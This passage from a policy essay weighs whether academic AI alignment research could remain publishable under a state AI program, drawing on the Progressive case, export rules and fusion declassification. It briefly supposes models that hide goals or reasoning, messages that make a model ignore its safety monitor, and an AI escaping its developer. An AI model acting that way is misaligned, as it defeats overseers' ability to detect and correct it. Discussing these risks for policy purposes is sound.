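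Judge Robert Warren stopped publication on March 9 and issued a longer injunction on March 26. He thought the article could help a country with the right industry get a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let anyone build one in a garage. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical and no statute had authorized an injunction, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorized one here. He also reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage its freedom to publish, while wrongly ruling against the government might lead to nuclear war.

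The magazine appealed. On September 16, before the appeals court ruled, a small Madison newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had put together much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day and never charged anyone. The Progressive published the article in its November issue.

The government had thus kept a magazine from publishing an article for six months, although neither the author nor his editors had ever promised to keep a secret. The case is a weak precedent for binding an outside researcher, because other courts need not follow a district judge and the appeals court never decided whether he was right. Warren's reasoning also depended on the article's subject being the hydrogen bomb, the most destructive weapon in existence.

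Suppose Congress passed a similar law for AI, and a professor with no government ties found a cheaper way to train models to follow complicated instructions. To block her paper, the government would have to persuade a judge that publishing it threatened grave and immediate harm, which would be hard because several other groups might soon find the same method. A tested method for making any model help with a biological weapon would be much closer to Morland's article, and a judge might well block its publication.

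A secrecy law could also keep people quiet without reaching an appeals court. Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it will help a foreign country can bring up to ten years in prison. Speakers at San Diego withdrew their papers in 1982 over vaguer threats, and few assistant professors would risk prosecution to test whether a new law was constitutional.

### A researcher with no federal money

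Suppose the government starts an AI program in 2028, and a professor in Pittsburgh uses a foundation grant to study deception in open-weight models and publishes everything. Her results count as fundamental research under the EAR, just as they do now. NSDD-189 does not cover her, but she doesn't need it because no agency has a contract that lets it restrict her.

An academic alignment researcher who independently discovers something that the program keeps secret could still publish it under the present classification rules. She would lose that ability only under a law like the Atomic Energy Act or a much narrower exclusion from export controls, or through her own choices, such as keeping results secret or giving somebody a veto over publication.

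Academic alignment researchers would have a bigger problem getting models worth studying than publishing their work. Aschenbrenner expects openly released models to lag a couple of years behind the best ones. If the program stopped companies from releasing new weights, researchers could still publish freely, but the models they could study would become less relevant each year.

The professor might also run short of computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supplies, to direct so much computing to the program that nobody else could train a frontier model. It is disputed whether the act allows this without Congress or the courts. The professor's experiments need far fewer chips than training a frontier model, but her university could wait a long time for new ones.

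### A researcher with an unclassified federal grant

Suppose she does the same study with an Energy Department grant and time on the Genesis platform. She may publish freely, so the work is fundamental research under both the EAR and NSDD-189. The department chose not to classify the project when it made the award.

The platform's vetting rules control who may log in to a government supercomputer. They restrict access to equipment, which the fundamental research exclusion has never covered. But if the department barred foreign students from the project itself, or insisted on approving papers, her results would lose the exclusion. The university should therefore make sure the award limits only the use of the machine.

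An academic researcher who owns her work has some protection against its later classification. According to MeriTalk, Genesis teams typically keep their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them. An official could not easily claim that the government owned her findings, but could still argue that it controlled them.

If her method turned out, partway through the project, to be very good at finding hidden goals in military AI systems, the department might decide at a periodic review that it had a claim to the results and classify them. She would then have to move the work into a secure room or stop, and her students from abroad would have to leave the project. If the president had withdrawn NSDD-189, the department could demand a veto over her papers without classifying the results.

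### A researcher with access to the program's models

An outside professor who wanted to study the most dangerous systems might have to ask the program for access, because the systems would exist nowhere else. The least intrusive form of access would let her send questions to a model on the program's computers, but even this might be hard to arrange. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese-made parts could carry hidden sabotage into a national project's data centers, and officials who feared this would hesitate to connect a university's network to theirs.

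If officials gave a university researcher access to a government-owned model on the condition that they approve her paper before publication, her findings would be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) until the officials cleared them. NSDD-189 would not entitle her to the model even if a federal grant paid her salary, because the directive limits restrictions on fundamental research but does not require agencies to share what they own.

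To look for a hidden goal inside the program's model, an academic researcher would probably need the weights. If they were classified, she would need a clearance and a secure room, and her work would no longer be fundamental research. It could qualify again if the program declassified the model and gave up its right to block her papers. Alternatively, she could study only an older model that the program had already released.

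Access to secrets might also affect her later work. Suppose she learns from the program that a certain training step teaches models to hide their reasoning, and a year later her own students find the same effect in an open model. Their experiment uses no government secrets, but she has signed a nondisclosure agreement and might have to show that she did not steer them towards the result. A careful university would keep her away from such projects or have her submit the draft for review. Keeping her away would resemble the division of labor on John Reece Roth's drone project, which soon broke down.

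Some professors would do better to decline access. The field would still need others to accept it, since nobody can test a model for hidden goals without using the model.

### A researcher employed inside the program

An alignment researcher on the program's staff would produce results for the government, which would ordinarily keep them secret, so her work would not be fundamental research. Reviewers would have to clear anything she presented at an open conference.

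That obligation could outlast the job. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information, but Snepp still had to give up his profits. A researcher who signed a similar agreement and later became a professor might have to submit papers about AI for government review for the rest of her career.

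Government employment alone would not make an alignment researcher's work secret. NSDD-189 covers federally funded laboratories as well as universities, and SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, does open research with Energy Department money. A state AI program could set up a similar branch, where staff studied released models and published their methods. Their work would be fundamental research as long as the branch held none of the program's secrets and the program had no power to block its papers.

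### Controlled fusion, 1951–1958

The United States once opened a field of civilian science that had begun as a secret government program. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission started funding research on controlled fusion, which aims to generate power by joining light atoms as the sun does. The astronomer Lyman Spitzer led one of the first projects, at Princeton, as part of a classified program that also included work on the hydrogen bomb.

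The commission's main security argument was that a fusion reactor would give off huge numbers of neutrons, which could be used to make plutonium for bombs. Its chairman from 1953, Lewis Strauss, also wanted the United States to build a reactor first. But by 1956 the case for secrecy was weakening. That April, Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb program, described Soviet fusion experiments in some detail in a lecture at a British atomic laboratory. The Americans could see that their rivals were working on similar machines and having similar trouble. A useful reactor, and any plutonium it might make, was also much further away than they had hoped.

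In September 1958, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, the United States and Britain made public nearly all their research on confining hot gas with magnets. Scientists described their machines and results, and some brought working equipment. They found that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had separately tried many of the same designs and run into the same instabilities.

Weapons design stayed secret. Much of the research on a later approach to fusion, which uses lasers to crush a tiny fuel pellet, also stayed secret because the physics is close to that of a hydrogen bomb. The government released most of that research only in the early 1990s. Officials treated this approach differently from the earlier one because it would reveal more about weapons, although both had the same peaceful aim.

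Openness let scientists check each other's claims, though it did not produce a working reactor. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported unusually high temperatures in a machine called a tokamak, and many Western scientists doubted the result. A British team took its own laser instrument to Moscow, measured the temperature and confirmed the result in 1969. American laboratories then began switching to tokamaks. Nobody could have arranged such a visit to a secret laboratory during the Cold War.

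The fusion precedent offers some hope for alignment research under a state program. Officials could release ways of detecting deception while keeping the weights and training methods of the best models secret, much as they released magnetic fusion research but not bomb design. The separation would be harder in AI, though, because a method that makes a model obey its developer can also make it more useful to an enemy. AI has also moved faster than fusion did, so safety findings kept secret for seven years, as fusion research was, might describe models that nobody still used. Seven years before 2026, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which could write a plausible paragraph but not reliably answer a question about it.

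### The case for secrecy

Aschenbrenner mainly argues that a rival could copy in minutes what took the United States years to develop. He estimates in *Lock Down the Labs* that American algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. That figure is an extrapolation from past progress, but the value of training methods is not in dispute, and alignment researchers have produced at least one very valuable method, training with human feedback. On this view, the government should keep alignment research secret along with other AI research.

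The best reply to his argument is that if academia contributes little to frontier methods, as he says, its papers cannot reveal many of them. His argument supports keeping the companies' training recipes secret and requiring professors who have seen them to do the same. It gives much less reason to restrict someone who experiments on a model that anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, can download.

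Aschenbrenner illustrates his case with Enrico Fermi, who found in 1940 that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor and was persuaded by the physicist Leo Szilard not to publish. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work, and the German program relied on heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks Fermi's silence may have changed the outcome of the war. Historians disagree about its importance, since some Germans suspected that impurities had spoiled the measurement, and pure graphite looked expensive. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, the story supports careful decisions about particular findings more than closing a field, because Fermi withheld one result voluntarily and went on with his research.

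Aschenbrenner concedes that strict security would slow American research. He argues that keeping a lead while moving at 90 percent of full speed is better than moving at full speed and having everything stolen. This is persuasive if the slowdown is about 10 percent, but he offers that number as an illustration. The slowdown could be larger in alignment research, where outsiders do much of the checking.

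The danger of revealing weaknesses is a better argument for restricting professors, because it applies even if they aren't at the frontier. Suppose a university group finds a sequence of ordinary-looking messages that makes a model ignore its safety monitor. If the military uses the same model, publishing the messages would help an enemy defeat it, much as publishing the frequencies of Michigan's radar jammers in 1971 would have helped an enemy defeat the jammers.

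Computer security researchers usually handle this by telling the developer first and publishing after a repair. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an argument by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the field, and that AI researchers should not simply adopt the customs of software security. A company can often repair a program in days, but a weakness built into a model during training may have no quick repair. For such a weakness, the group could publish its existence and a way to detect it, but withhold the messages. Keeping the details secret for as long as the military depended on the model would be reasonable, and would still leave most alignment papers unrestricted.

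### The case for openness

The strongest reason to keep alignment research open is that a developer can be wrong about its own model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) compares the field with other safety-critical engineering, where reviewers expect to see all the evidence, and argues that researchers should release their plans, data, tests and saved model versions from the start. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites Charnock and colleagues, who argue that evaluators with limited access miss more problems. Both risks would be greater under a state program, because its managers would be racing a rival and could classify embarrassing results.

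However, releasing saved versions of a frontier model would give its weights to everyone, including the people the program was mainly meant to stop. Outside checking on that scale is unrealistic for the most capable models. The paper's comparison with aircraft software is imperfect, since regulators can inspect that software without publishing it.

Supporters of secrecy can argue that reviewers with security clearances would be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts whose approval the program would need before each major step, along with internal auditors and a procedure for staff to raise disagreements. A panel outside the employee's chain of command would hear a complaint, and a representative could present it to keep the employee anonymous. This is much better than relying on managers. But Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that legal protection for people who use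 such procedures is untested, and that protection for contractors requires a "substantial and specific danger," which is difficult to prove for a system that has not yet done any harm.

Cleared reviewers also depend on the program for their access, and there would be few of them, so a sensible program would want open research in addition to their review. If university groups had already tested a deception detector on many released models, the reviewers would know how often it failed and would not have to rely on the inventor's word.

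Secrecy would also shrink the field, because a rule limiting alignment research to citizens with clearances would exclude many of the doctoral students who now do it. The best reply is that a determined government can make exceptions. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first reactor for the Manhattan Project, and British scientists worked at Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner suggests a coalition that would include Britain, Japan and South Korea. Such exceptions could bring in famous scientists from allied countries, but they would do little for a first-year student from Shanghai whose talent is not yet known.

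The last argument for openness is that Americans would be safer if Chinese developers could control their own systems. An AI system that escapes its developer in Beijing could attack computers in Ohio. In the early 1960s, American officials likewise spoke publicly about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

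Unlike a lock on a bomb, which does not make the bomb more powerful, an alignment method may make an AI system more useful. A Chinese military that could trust its AI agents would probably use more of them. This is a good reason to assess each method by what it does. A program could freely share tests that reveal deception, and evidence that a common training practice makes models less honest, because these would help a rival avoid an accident without adding much to what its systems can do. It would have to think much harder about sharing a technique that made military agents follow orders reliably, even if a professor had invented it for safety.
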